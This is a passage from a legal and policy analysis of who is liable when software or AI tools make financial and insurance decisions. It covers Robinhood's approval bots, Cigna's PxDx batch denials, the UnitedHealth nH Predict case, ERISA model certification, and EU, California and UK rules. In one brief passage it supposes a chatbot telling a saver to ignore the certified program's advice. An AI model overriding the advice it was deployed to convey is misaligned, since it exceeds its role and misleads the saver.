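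Compensation would be harder to calculate for an AI tool's error than for AXA Rosenberg's. A consulting firm estimated the losses from AXA Rosenberg's error by working out, month by month, how much extra risk it had added to each portfolio and how that had affected returns. An AI tool may have no single correct version to compare against. One retrained version might have rejected the retiree's bond, while another might have recommended buying $20,000 of it instead of $80,000. Ignoring what the rest of the money would have earned, the fault cost the retiree $60,000 in the first case and $45,000 in the second. AEGON's settlement avoided such estimates by returning fees and commissions instead of compensating for losses. But if the retiree had paid a 3 percent commission, that approach would return only $2,400.

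Liability based on knowledge also works less well when the developer is a separate company. AXA Rosenberg's research center was itself a registered investment adviser, so the SEC could charge it directly. A software vendor that discovered the problem with unrated bonds might not be registered. The broker-dealer might never see the vendor's test results, and the broker would know even less. The Transamerica case suggests that the broker-dealer could still be liable if it had reason to ask for those results and did not. The AEGON case suggests that a manager responsible for checking the tool could also be liable.

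## Human approvals made by software: Robinhood options accounts and Cigna claims

AEGON chose to promise its investors human judgment, but some rules require it. A qualified supervisor must approve a brokerage customer for options trading, and in many states a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At the broker Robinhood, software did most of the work of approving customers, and patients accuse the insurer Cigna of using software for most of the work of reviewing claims.

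### Robinhood's approval bots

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price by a set date. Customers can lose everything they paid for an option, or far more than they received for selling one. FINRA's Rule 2360 therefore requires firms to vet customers before they trade options, even if the firm never recommends a trade. The firm must try to learn the customer's age, income, net worth, objectives and investment experience. A registered options principal (a supervisor who has passed an exam on options) or another qualified supervisor must then approve or reject the account in writing.

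Robinhood started offering options in December 2017 and relied on software it called "option account approval bots" to approve accounts. In June 2021, FINRA announced that it had found the firm's principals gave the bots only limited oversight. The bots used information that customers reported about themselves and often approved people whose information was inconsistent or illogical.

FINRA's announcement does not list the answers that got through, but two hypothetical cases show how this could happen. A 20-year-old who claims more than three years of options trading would normally have started before being old enough to open an account alone. Or suppose the retiree reports no experience and is rejected, then applies again ten minutes later and claims five years. Software that checks only the latest form would approve the second application, but a principal who saw both would ask which one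 was true.

Robinhood approved thousands of customers who either did not meet its own eligibility criteria or had red flags in their accounts. Testing the bots on sample applications should have exposed the first kind of mistake, because the firm had already written the rules the bots failed to apply. Red flags are harder to test for, because the firm has to think of each one in advance. A principal who read even a few hundred approvals might have noticed warning signs the programmers had not considered.

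The bots made approval much faster. Robinhood customers could start trading options instantly, while approval could take days at Schwab and E-Trade, according to Financial Planning's *Robinhood's lucrative options-trading platform attracts mounting scrutiny*. A longer wait does not prove that a principal thought about the application.

FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. This was the largest penalty FINRA had ever ordered, but it also covered false statements to millions of customers, system outages and tens of thousands of unreported complaints. FINRA did not say how much of the fine was for the bots. More than $7 million of the restitution was for losses caused by false statements and more than $5 million was for the outages, which leaves at most about $600,000 for customers whom the bots should have rejected. Robinhood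 neither admitted nor denied the charges, and FINRA announced no action against the principals.

Concern about Robinhood's screening had grown after a 20-year-old customer saw a negative balance of more than $700,000 and died by suicide in June 2020. FINRA discussed his death in connection with inaccurate balances Robinhood had displayed, not the bots, so the case does not show that a principal would have refused him an options account. State regulators also investigated how Robinhood supervised its options approvals and reached settlements such as the Iowa Insurance Division's *Consent Order* (2023).

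### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. When a doctor's office submits a claim after treating a patient, the software compares the procedure with the diagnosis. Cigna can pay automatically if they match. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

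In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used this system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors accounted for at least 264,000 of the denials. Former employees said that medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

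One patient was Nick van Terheyden, a physician, whose own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though his doctor had used the test to find the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and overturned the decision. The second Cigna doctor had at least considered his records, so looking at the file does not guarantee a sensible decision.

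Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without checking them, because processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx therefore did not always replace careful human review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the PxDx list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for whatever the diagnosis. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Those savings would disappear if a doctor had to study each claim.

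Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system could not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that its denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He still defended the system because he thought it stopped payments for unneeded care and lowered costs.

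Muney's argument would be stronger if Cigna had rejected claims for missing paperwork. Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims, but they do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, and a doctor signed the letter.

### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial. The patients say in the same report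 that the doctors were only rubber-stamping denials.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Under the patients' health plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the algorithm. Drozd rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

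The doctors do not fit Elish's moral crumple zone, because Cigna did not blame them. It used their involvement to argue that nothing had failed. The patients sued the company, not the doctors, and under Drozd's reasoning a signature alone would not fulfill Cigna's promise. But Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume the patients' account was true, and the patients still have to prove what the doctors did.

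Drozd dismissed the patients' main claim, which sought the benefits themselves, because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six patients from the case because PxDx had not processed their claims. A fourth left in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two remain, and only one still has a claim under California law.

By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Later that month, the parties proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by October 29, 2026, with the last brief on that request due in March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases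 are sharing depositions.

The UnitedHealth case concerns a different kind of tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed it. The lawsuit dates from November 2023, according to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). The plaintiffs, who include the estates of deceased patients, say UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, against the advice of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

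The surviving claims against UnitedHealth, like those against Cigna, depend on what the insurer promised. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay.

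In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company then received an extra month because some records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts on class certification to September.

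In August the two sides were arguing over whether the plaintiffs could recover the extra premiums they say members paid for a plan that did not deliver what it promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the company waited too long to raise it. Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the court had not decided whether physicians or software had ended the patients' care.

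### What California requires of the clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when health plans and insurers use "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. Because the law also covers any "other software tool," an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx is not an algorithm.

Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code would struggle to meet that requirement.

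The law also requires the tool to use information about the individual patient and bars it from basing its decision only on data about a group. A tool like nH Predict could still compare a patient with thousands of earlier ones, but it could not base its answer on that comparison alone. Insurers must periodically review how well their tools perform and let state regulators inspect the tools.

California already required a qualified professional to make these denials before SB 1120, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older provision. The new law adds detail about what the professional must consider. It sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer could give its doctors access to every file but too little time to open any of them. It also does not require insurers to report how often clinicians disagree with the software.

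The law also does not cover everyone, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage (the subject of the UnitedHealth case) or health plans that employers fund themselves. Patients in those plans must rely mainly on federal rules and the wording of their plans.

### Telling real review from rubber-stamping

A signature shows who approved a decision but not whether they examined it. Five kinds of evidence can help an outsider find out.

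Time per case is the easiest to measure. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if ProPublica's figure is right, Cigna's doctors could not have reviewed most of these claims individually. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for two months. An investigator would need the time for each claim, because averages can mislead. A doctor who spends one second on each of 99 claims and ten minutes on the last averages about seven seconds. Enough time also does not guarantee independent judgment, since experiments have found that people can rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

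The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. Cigna said its doctors looked at the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. A doctor with only those facts can check that the software applied the list correctly, but cannot tell whether the patient is an exception to it. Van Terheyden was tested because of bone pain, which a list of codes might not have included. For the same reason, a principal at Robinhood would have needed to see a customer's earlier applications or be able to ask the customer a question.

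Reviewers must be able to refuse without being punished. Cigna's doctors could formally reject a proposed denial, but the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). This is one doctor's account, and her work included decisions about life-saving drugs, not just small claims. Still, a doctor with a quota will tend to agree if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes of reading.

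UnitedHealth's staff may have faced more direct pressure. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted patients' rehabilitation stays to be within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected. For a 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. An employee with that target could hardly use independent judgment about when a patient was ready to go home.

The override rate, or how often reviewers reject the software's answer, is harder to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that nobody is checking or that the software is nearly always right. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 denials and the doctor overrides two. The doctor did well if independent doctors read the full files and find that only those two were wrong, but missed at least 48 if they find 50 wrong denials. The rate means little until somebody has independently checked a sample. A firm could also add 20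 denials that it knows are wrong to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer stops, which would be none if the reviewer clicks through whole batches.

Appeals are a poor substitute for that check because few patients make them. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have gone unchallenged. Appeals may be far rarer across the industry. PBS News Hour cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

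Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of requests for advance approval, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to a May 2023 report by ProPublica. That success rate can't be applied to all of Cigna's denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and because those requests did not go through PxDx. Cigna argues in court that its doctors would overturn a PxDx denial on appeal if they received evidence that the service was necessary. That is a reason to trust the appeals process, but it also suggests that the first decision was sometimes made without the evidence it needed.

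Finally, outsiders need records to check whether a human review was real. Reporters could calculate the time per claim only because Cigna had tracked its doctors' speed and they obtained the internal documents. A useful record would show which parts of the file the reviewer opened, how long they spent on it, whether they changed the result and why. Even a good record can be misleading if the reviewer knows what it measures. A doctor could leave each file open for five minutes while doing something else, so planting errors in files to see whether reviewers catch them is a better test than timing the reviews.

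### Why FINRA could act sooner

FINRA sanctioned Robinhood three and a half years after the firm began offering options. That was slow, but the Cigna case has taken longer. Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade when ProPublica reported on it, and the first trial over PxDx will not start before late 2027.

FINRA had written the rule that Robinhood broke, which specified who had to approve an account and what the firm had to find out first. FINRA could also demand the firm's records and discipline it for refusing. The families suing UnitedHealth had to ask a judge for documents, and they won their main order 28 months after they sued.

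FINRA also did not have to prove that each bad approval had cost a customer money. Private plaintiffs usually have to show how they were harmed, and those who want to represent a class must show that its members' cases have enough in common. Cigna argues that the patients' cases differ too much, because each test has its own coverage policy, only some patients appealed, and many never had to pay the bill. The patients answer that Cigna used the same process for everyone. If the court agrees with Cigna, each patient would have to sue separately, and few would do that over a $350 blood test.

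Health insurance has no close equivalent of FINRA. States regulate the policies that insurers sell, the US Department of Labor oversees employers' health plans, and a separate federal agency runs Medicare. Several state and federal regulators were looking into PxDx by May 2023, when a congressional committee also asked Cigna for documents. Maryland's insurance regulator had told ProPublica that the system as described raised "some red flags", and California's former insurance commissioner thought it should be investigated. But a state regulator that found a violation could act only on the plans it regulated.

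Robinhood's fast settlement had drawbacks too, because it left no public ruling on how much a principal may delegate to software and returned little or nothing to customers for the bots' mistakes. The Cigna case could produce such a ruling, though perhaps not much money. The patients' claim for benefits is gone, and their remaining federal claim mainly allows a court to order changes in Cigna's conduct, such as having a doctor read the denied claims and review them again.

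## Retirement plans and certified computer models

In the Robinhood and Cigna cases, the dispute over how much human approval counted began after the software had made its decisions. US retirement law has two arrangements that settle much of that question before the software advises anyone. One makes the people who build and sell a computer model legally responsible for its advice. The other lets a firm present a model's advice, provided the firm cannot change it.

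Both exist because of a strict rule on conflicts of interest. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs workplace retirement plans such as 401(k)s, in which employees usually choose their own investments from a menu. Anyone paid to advise these savers is generally a fiduciary, and a fiduciary may not give advice that brings extra fees to itself or its affiliates. Suppose the retiree's $200,000 is still in a former employer's 401(k), and the fund company that runs the plan recommends its own fund, which charges 0.8 percent a year, over a similar one that charges 0.2 percent. A retiree who followed that advice would pay an extra $1,200 a year, and the company would have broken the law even if it had disclosed the conflict.

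The Pension Protection Act of 2006 added an exemption to ERISA, section 408(g), that lets a firm advise savers to buy investments that earn it money if either the adviser's pay does not vary with what they choose or all the advice comes from a certified computer model. The Department of Labor's *Investment Advice* (2011), the regulation that put the exemption into effect, sets out the detailed conditions.

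### What the model must do

The model must apply generally accepted investment theories, take fees into account, and give appropriate weight to the factors it uses to estimate returns. It must prompt savers for their age, time horizon, risk tolerance, current investments, other assets or income, and preferences, and use whatever they provide. It must also consider every investment on the plan's menu except annuities and anything the saver asks to leave out. The Department had planned to let models exclude the employer's own stock too, but concluded that software could account for it. The Department was less sure that software could value the lifetime income from an annuity.

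The model may not "inappropriately favor" the adviser's own products or products that earn the adviser more. Because the rule bars only inappropriate favoring, a fund company's model can still recommend the company's own fund if the recommendation is justified, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

The Department left other conditions open too. It chose not to define "generally accepted", because a fixed list might keep advisers from improving their methods and because commenters agreed on little beyond modern portfolio theory, which judges investments by what they add to a whole portfolio's risk and return. It also declined to require questions about a saver's need for cash. A model could therefore apparently meet every condition without including a question about the retiree's coming medical bill. Massachusetts criticized this kind of gap in robo-advisers' questionnaires.

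### Certification and the yearly audit

Before using the model, the adviser must get a signed certificate in which an independent expert confirms that the model meets these conditions. The expert must explain in the certificate how they tested the model and disclose any limits imposed on their choice of tests. For example, if the fund company refused to let the expert test how the model ranked the company's own funds, the expert would have to record the refusal.

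An independent check of this kind would probably have stopped AEGON from launching a fund whose model produced allocations that did not add up to 100 percent. It might have missed AXA Rosenberg's conversion error, which the firm's own simulations did not reveal.

The expert cannot have built the model and cannot receive more than 10 percent of its annual revenue from the adviser. An expert with $5 million in revenue could still earn $500,000 from one adviser, enough to make it want repeat business. The Department set no specific qualifications for experts and rejected a proposal to make them fiduciaries. The adviser is responsible for choosing the expert prudently, but a saver harmed by an expert's careless certification might have no claim under ERISA against that expert.

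Every year an independent auditor, who cannot be the certifier, must check the arrangement and the advice it produced. The auditor may use a sample, but may need to expand it if they find a pattern of failures. Confirming that the firm followed its own procedures is not enough, since a check of that kind at Western International Securities would have found many L Bond forms in order.

The auditor reports to the adviser and to whoever authorized the service for the plan, typically the employer. An individual retirement account (IRA) usually has no employer to watch over it, so the adviser must send the Department any IRA audit report that finds a violation.

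The adviser also has the burden of proving that it met every condition and must keep the necessary records for at least six years. By contrast, the patients suing Cigna have to obtain the company's records and prove what its doctors did. An adviser that fails a condition loses the exemption for the affected advice and may owe excise taxes. If the failures form a pattern, it loses the exemption for all the advice it gave while the pattern lasted.

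### Developers and sellers as fiduciaries

Section 408(g) treats anyone who develops the model, or who markets the model or the advice program, as a fiduciary. It therefore covers a software company that FINRA's rules and Regulation Best Interest do not. ERISA makes fiduciaries personally liable for losses that their breaches cause a plan, and savers can sue to recover them. The retiree could bring such a claim against the developer even if the two never had a contract. The retiree could not bring it over money in an ordinary IRA, because ERISA's fiduciary duties do not apply there.

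One commenter told the Department that this provision was too broad and that it would raise costs and discourage companies from supplying models. The Department replied that Congress had written it into the statute. But Congress also let the Department create a way for one party to take on the duty alone.

To volunteer as the sole fiduciary for a model, a company must sign a statement that it is the only fiduciary by reason of developing or marketing the model, and give a copy to whoever authorized the service. The company must develop or market the model and be a registered investment adviser, bank, insurer or broker-dealer, or an affiliate of one. An unregistered software company with no such affiliation therefore cannot volunteer, but it can avoid the duty if a regulated firm that markets its model does.

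A firm that actually advises savers remains a fiduciary even if another company has made the election. The election settles in advance which company is accountable for building and selling the model, so the companies cannot argue about that later. The regulation requires a copy of the election statement for the employer that authorized the service, but not for the retiree. The company that signs may be unable to inspect or repair the model. If a broker-dealer makes the election and the vendor's model is faulty, the broker-dealer would have to rely on its contract to make the vendor fix the model or share the cost.

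### The SunAmerica opinion

Five years before Congress created the exemption, the financial company SunAmerica asked the Department of Labor for permission to offer retirement plan participants portfolios that could include its own funds. The Department's *Advisory Opinion 2001-09A* (2001) concluded that SunAmerica did not need an exemption. ERISA forbids fiduciaries to use their authority to earn themselves extra fees, but under SunAmerica's proposal an independent expert would decide what to recommend. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, identifies the expert as Ibbotson.

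SunAmerica could give research and even algorithms to the expert, but the expert alone controlled the method. Programmers with no ties to SunAmerica would write the software. SunAmerica could not change the program's output or use discretion in passing it on. Its payments could not exceed 5 percent of the expert's income, and it could not hire or drop the expert based on how much the portfolios earned SunAmerica.

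Savers could either receive a recommendation and decide for themselves or have the program's choice carried out automatically. In the automatic service, people called facilitators contacted savers at least once a quarter to update their information, but they could not choose or recommend a portfolio.

Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to examine a tool's pick before passing it on, but a facilitator who changed the pick would undermine the legal basis of the program. Restricting the facilitator makes sense if the main danger is that the firm will steer savers toward its own funds. But it also means that nobody who talks to the saver can correct a mistake. If the retiree mentions the medical bill, the facilitator can only enter it on the expert's worksheet, assuming the worksheet has a place for it.

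SunAmerica was still a fiduciary and had to select and monitor the service prudently. It could not correct the output itself, but if it learned that the expert's program had a serious error, it would presumably have to stop using the program or get the expert to fix it. The Department did not address whether the expert was also a fiduciary. That is the main difference from section 408(g), which makes the model's developer answerable unless another company takes on the duty.

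The 2006 exemption also limits human discretion, since all advice given under a computer-model arrangement must come from the model. An earlier version of the regulation would have let advisers add individual advice, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rules Implement PPA Investment Advice Exemption* (2012). The Department of Labor withdrew that version in 2009 after commenters questioned whether it would control advisers' conflicts of interest. The Department had more reason to distrust the adviser, who might be paid to change the model's advice, than the model. California's law on insurance denials, by contrast, requires human judgment because legislators distrusted the software.

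Neither arrangement guarantees low-cost investments. PLANSPONSOR noted that a SunAmerica portfolio might contain only the firm's own funds. If a plan offers only expensive funds, an independent expert will recommend expensive funds, so the employer still has to select good ones for the plan.

### How much firms use each arrangement

The SunAmerica design seems to have spread quickly. A columnist recalled in PLANSPONSOR's *IMHO* that "just about every large" plan provider seemed to set up something similar within months, reaching millions of savers, often at no extra charge. This is one observer's impression, not a count. Some firms were probably using the design already, since Groom Law Group's *DOL Advisory Opinion Clarifies Application of Prohibited Transaction Rules* described the structure as common when the opinion came out.

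The government does not count the firms that use the exemption, because they file almost nothing. In 2011 the Department of Labor expected about 16,000 firms to use it. The Department's *Statutory Exemption for the Provision of Investment Advice to Participants and Beneficiaries*, a paperwork estimate for the exemption's 2024 renewal, puts the number at 8,938 firms and 125,505 plans. Its figure for firms assumes that half of all those advising plans and IRAs would use the exemption, "based on feedback from the Industry". Both forecasts are weak evidence of how many savers get advice from a certified model, because they also include firms that, instead of using a model, keep their advisers' pay the same whichever investments savers choose.

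The exemption had some clear disadvantages. The regulation took effect in December 2011, ten years after the SunAmerica opinion, and left the opinion in force. Firms that already had a SunAmerica-style program would have taken on a certification requirement and a yearly audit by switching. The Department's 2024 figures imply that the average firm's lawyers would spend about 95 hours a year helping with certification, costing about $15,800, excluding the expert's fee. That estimate assumes yearly recertification, which the regulation does not require. IRAs also had to wait, because Congress doubted that a model could consider every investment an IRA can hold, according to Mondaq's *DOL Proposes Rules on Investment Advice Exemption for 401k Plans*.

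The exemption is still available, and the eCFR lists both sections of the regulation. But a firm can avoid the exemption's conditions by using the SunAmerica design or by having no conflict that needs an exemption. In either case, section 408(g) does not make the developer a fiduciary. A developer can therefore avoid that liability by selling only to firms that do not rely on the exemption, which weakens an otherwise strong rule.

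There is also little evidence that certified models give better advice. In 2011 the Department of Labor estimated that the new advice would prevent $7 billion to $18 billion of investment mistakes a year, but it assumed that every permitted kind of advice would work equally well.

### Certifying a model that keeps changing

If a change to a model may affect whether it meets the conditions, the adviser must get a new certificate before using the changed model. Entering this month's fund fees in a conventional model probably would not require one, but changing the weight it gives past returns probably would. It is hard to tell which changes to an AI model require a new certificate, because retraining it can change any of its answers. If a vendor retrains its model every week and the expert needs a month to test it, the newest version will never have a certificate.

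The firm could instead keep using a certified version and switch to a newly certified one every six months. The regulation allows this, but the firm would need a contract barring the vendor from updating the model without permission. Otherwise the firm could unknowingly give uncertified advice for months and lose the exemption for the whole period. Waiting for a certificate would also delay repairs, so a firm that found a serious fault might have to suspend the model.

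One certificate might be able to cover every firm that buys the same model, which InvestmentNews' *The computer-driven advice model* called a "factory certification". It could cover the parts that are the same at every firm, such as the method for balancing risk and return. But the expert also has to check whether the model favors the adviser's own products, which differ from firm to firm. An estimated six companies supply the models, so sharing the common tests would save a lot of work, but a mistake in those tests could affect thousands of firms.

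Generative AI adds a problem because it can give different answers to the same question. The regulation does not explicitly require identical answers, so an expert could test whether the answers are acceptable as a group. Suppose two funds differ only in who sells them, and the adviser sells one. A neutral model should pick each about half the time. If a model picked the adviser's fund in 5,300 of 10,000 independent trials, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but a saver who saw only one answer could not detect the bias.

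An expert would find it harder to certify that a computer model applies generally accepted investment theories if nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers. A firm could avoid this problem by using generative AI only to talk to savers and a conventional program to choose the investments. The expert would still need to test the conversation, because a chatbot that told a saver to ignore the program's answer would be giving its own advice.

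If the model's answers vary between runs, the front person could also regain the discretion that both arrangements try to remove. Suppose the model recommends the firm's own fund in 30 percent of runs. A representative who can run it five times and show the saver only the preferred answer has an 83 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The answer shown would come from a certified model, but the representative would have selected it. To prevent this, the firm could make the software always return the same answer for the same information, and log every run so that the auditor could see repeated attempts.

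## Rules that bar blaming the software: the EU, California and the UK

Section 408(g) can make developers liable, but only when firms use its exemption. A simpler approach is to bar anyone from blaming the software. The EU has applied such a rule to investment firms since 2018, and a broader California rule took effect in January 2026. UK regulators get a similar result by holding a named executive responsible for each part of a firm's business, including its technology.

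### The EU's rule on automated advice

EU law requires an investment firm to assess whether its advice suits the client. Under Article 54(1) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, giving advice "in whole or in part through an automated or semi-automated system" does not reduce the firm's responsibility for that assessment. The article, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 54 Assessment of suitability and suitability reports*, also forbids firms to create "ambiguity or confusion" about their responsibilities.

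The words "in part" extend the rule to cases where a human passes on the system's output. If the retiree's broker-dealer were an EU firm, it could not escape responsibility by pointing to its brokers' judgment, because it answers for the whole assessment. Nor could it escape by selling the retiree an insurance product that invested in the same bond, because EIOPA's *Automated advice*, from the EU insurance regulator's rulebook, contains a parallel rule for insurance-based investments.

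The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, published its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* in 2023. MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment services. Under the guidelines, a disclaimer does not limit the firm's responsibility, and firms should not ask clients to confirm that an investment is suitable. The form on which the retiree accepted the risk would therefore do little to limit the firm's responsibility.

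Under the guidelines, firms should also test and monitor the algorithms behind their recommendations, even when clients deal only with a person. They should document each algorithm's purpose and design, keep the test results and control any changes. If an error is likely to make the advice unsuitable, they should consider suspending the advice, which AXA Rosenberg did not do when it found its conversion error. ESMA asks firms to be especially careful about putting much of a client's money with one issuer, and suggests setting limits in advance. A 10 percent limit, for example, would have stopped the tool from recommending that the retiree put 40 percent of their savings into one bond.

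Staff who help define a tool should understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind its algorithms and be able to review its advice. This standard is hard to meet for an AI model that nobody can fully explain. The standard also works better for tools that firms build themselves, since a vendor's engineers are not the firm's staff.

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (May 2024) applies the existing rules to AI in services for retail investors. It places responsibility for a firm's decisions on its management body, typically the board, whether people or AI tools make them. The board should understand how the firm uses AI. Firms should also control their employees' use of tools such as ChatGPT, including use that senior managers don't know about, so a firm would still have a problem if its broker secretly asked a chatbot to pick the retiree's bond.

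In its statement, ESMA expects firms to record the data and algorithms they use, how they reach decisions, and any changes they make. It also warns that firms and clients may rely too much on AI. But the statement is initial guidance, and it does not set out how much a broker must check before passing on a recommendation.

Article 54(1) also refers only to the firm, whereas Regulation Best Interest binds the individual broker too. It can be unclear which employee gave the advice. In March 2026 somebody asked ESMA whether an employee who meets the client and explains the recommendation is giving investment advice, or only acting under supervision, when a colleague or a partly automated system assesses whether the recommendation is suitable. ESMA's *Attribution of investment advice in split or system-supported workflows* (2026) lists the question as rejected and gives no reason.

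A related question from February, which appears alongside ESMA's *Personal recommendation and suitability statement* (2026), is about what happens if a firm completes the paperwork with a qualified employee's login but the employee doesn't know they are supposed to be supervising. That would not be meaningful human review. The questions don't show how often this happens, but at least one person thought the existing guidance was unclear on this point.

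ESMA also published an article on AI adoption in February 2026, summarized in Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 3* (2026). The ESMA article analyzes a survey of firms and does not set new rules.

### California's ban on one defense

California's AB 316 applies to civil lawsuits in general, not just those about investments. As introduced in January 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered defendants who "developed or used" AI. Legislators later added defendants who modified AI, which would include a broker-dealer that retrained a vendor's model on its own data. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0.

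California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was concerned about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), but the law defines AI broadly enough to include a tool that recommends bonds.

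AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the software, but it doesn't create a new reason to sue. The retiree would still have to prove that the broker, the firm or the developer was careless or broke some other duty, and that this caused the loss. Defendants can still use any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, so the broker, the firm and the developer can still blame one another.

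Suppose a jury decides that the firm was 50 percent at fault, the developer 30 percent and the retiree 20 percent. The retiree lost $60,000, and the award would be $48,000 after subtracting the retiree's own 20 percent share. For financial losses, California generally lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any defendant who was at fault, so the retiree could still get $48,000 from the firm if the developer had gone bankrupt. The firm would then have to try to recover the developer's share.

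A developer barred from arguing that its model acted autonomously might still make much of the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen the model's recommendation. Matthias made almost the same point about learning machines. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that courts should not excuse a developer just because the particular way its system caused harm was new or obscure.

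Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, which would help the retiree. Even if the developer could not have predicted that its tool would choose this bond for this customer, it could have foreseen that a tool for choosing bonds would sometimes underestimate the risk of default.

The retiree would face two other obstacles. California courts are often reluctant to let people sue for negligence over a purely financial loss when they had no relationship with the defendant, which would protect many developers. And AB 316 refers to an "action", which in California law normally means a court case. Most claims against brokers go to arbitration, and it is unclear whether arbitrators would have to apply AB 316. They might still reject an attempt to blame the software, since the broker and the firm owe their own duties to the customer.

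### Named executives in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for, so regulators know whom to question about a breach in one of those areas. As Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing* (2023) explains, a senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules.

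Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB was moving from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform that SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, was building. Abarca was responsible for the move and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company.

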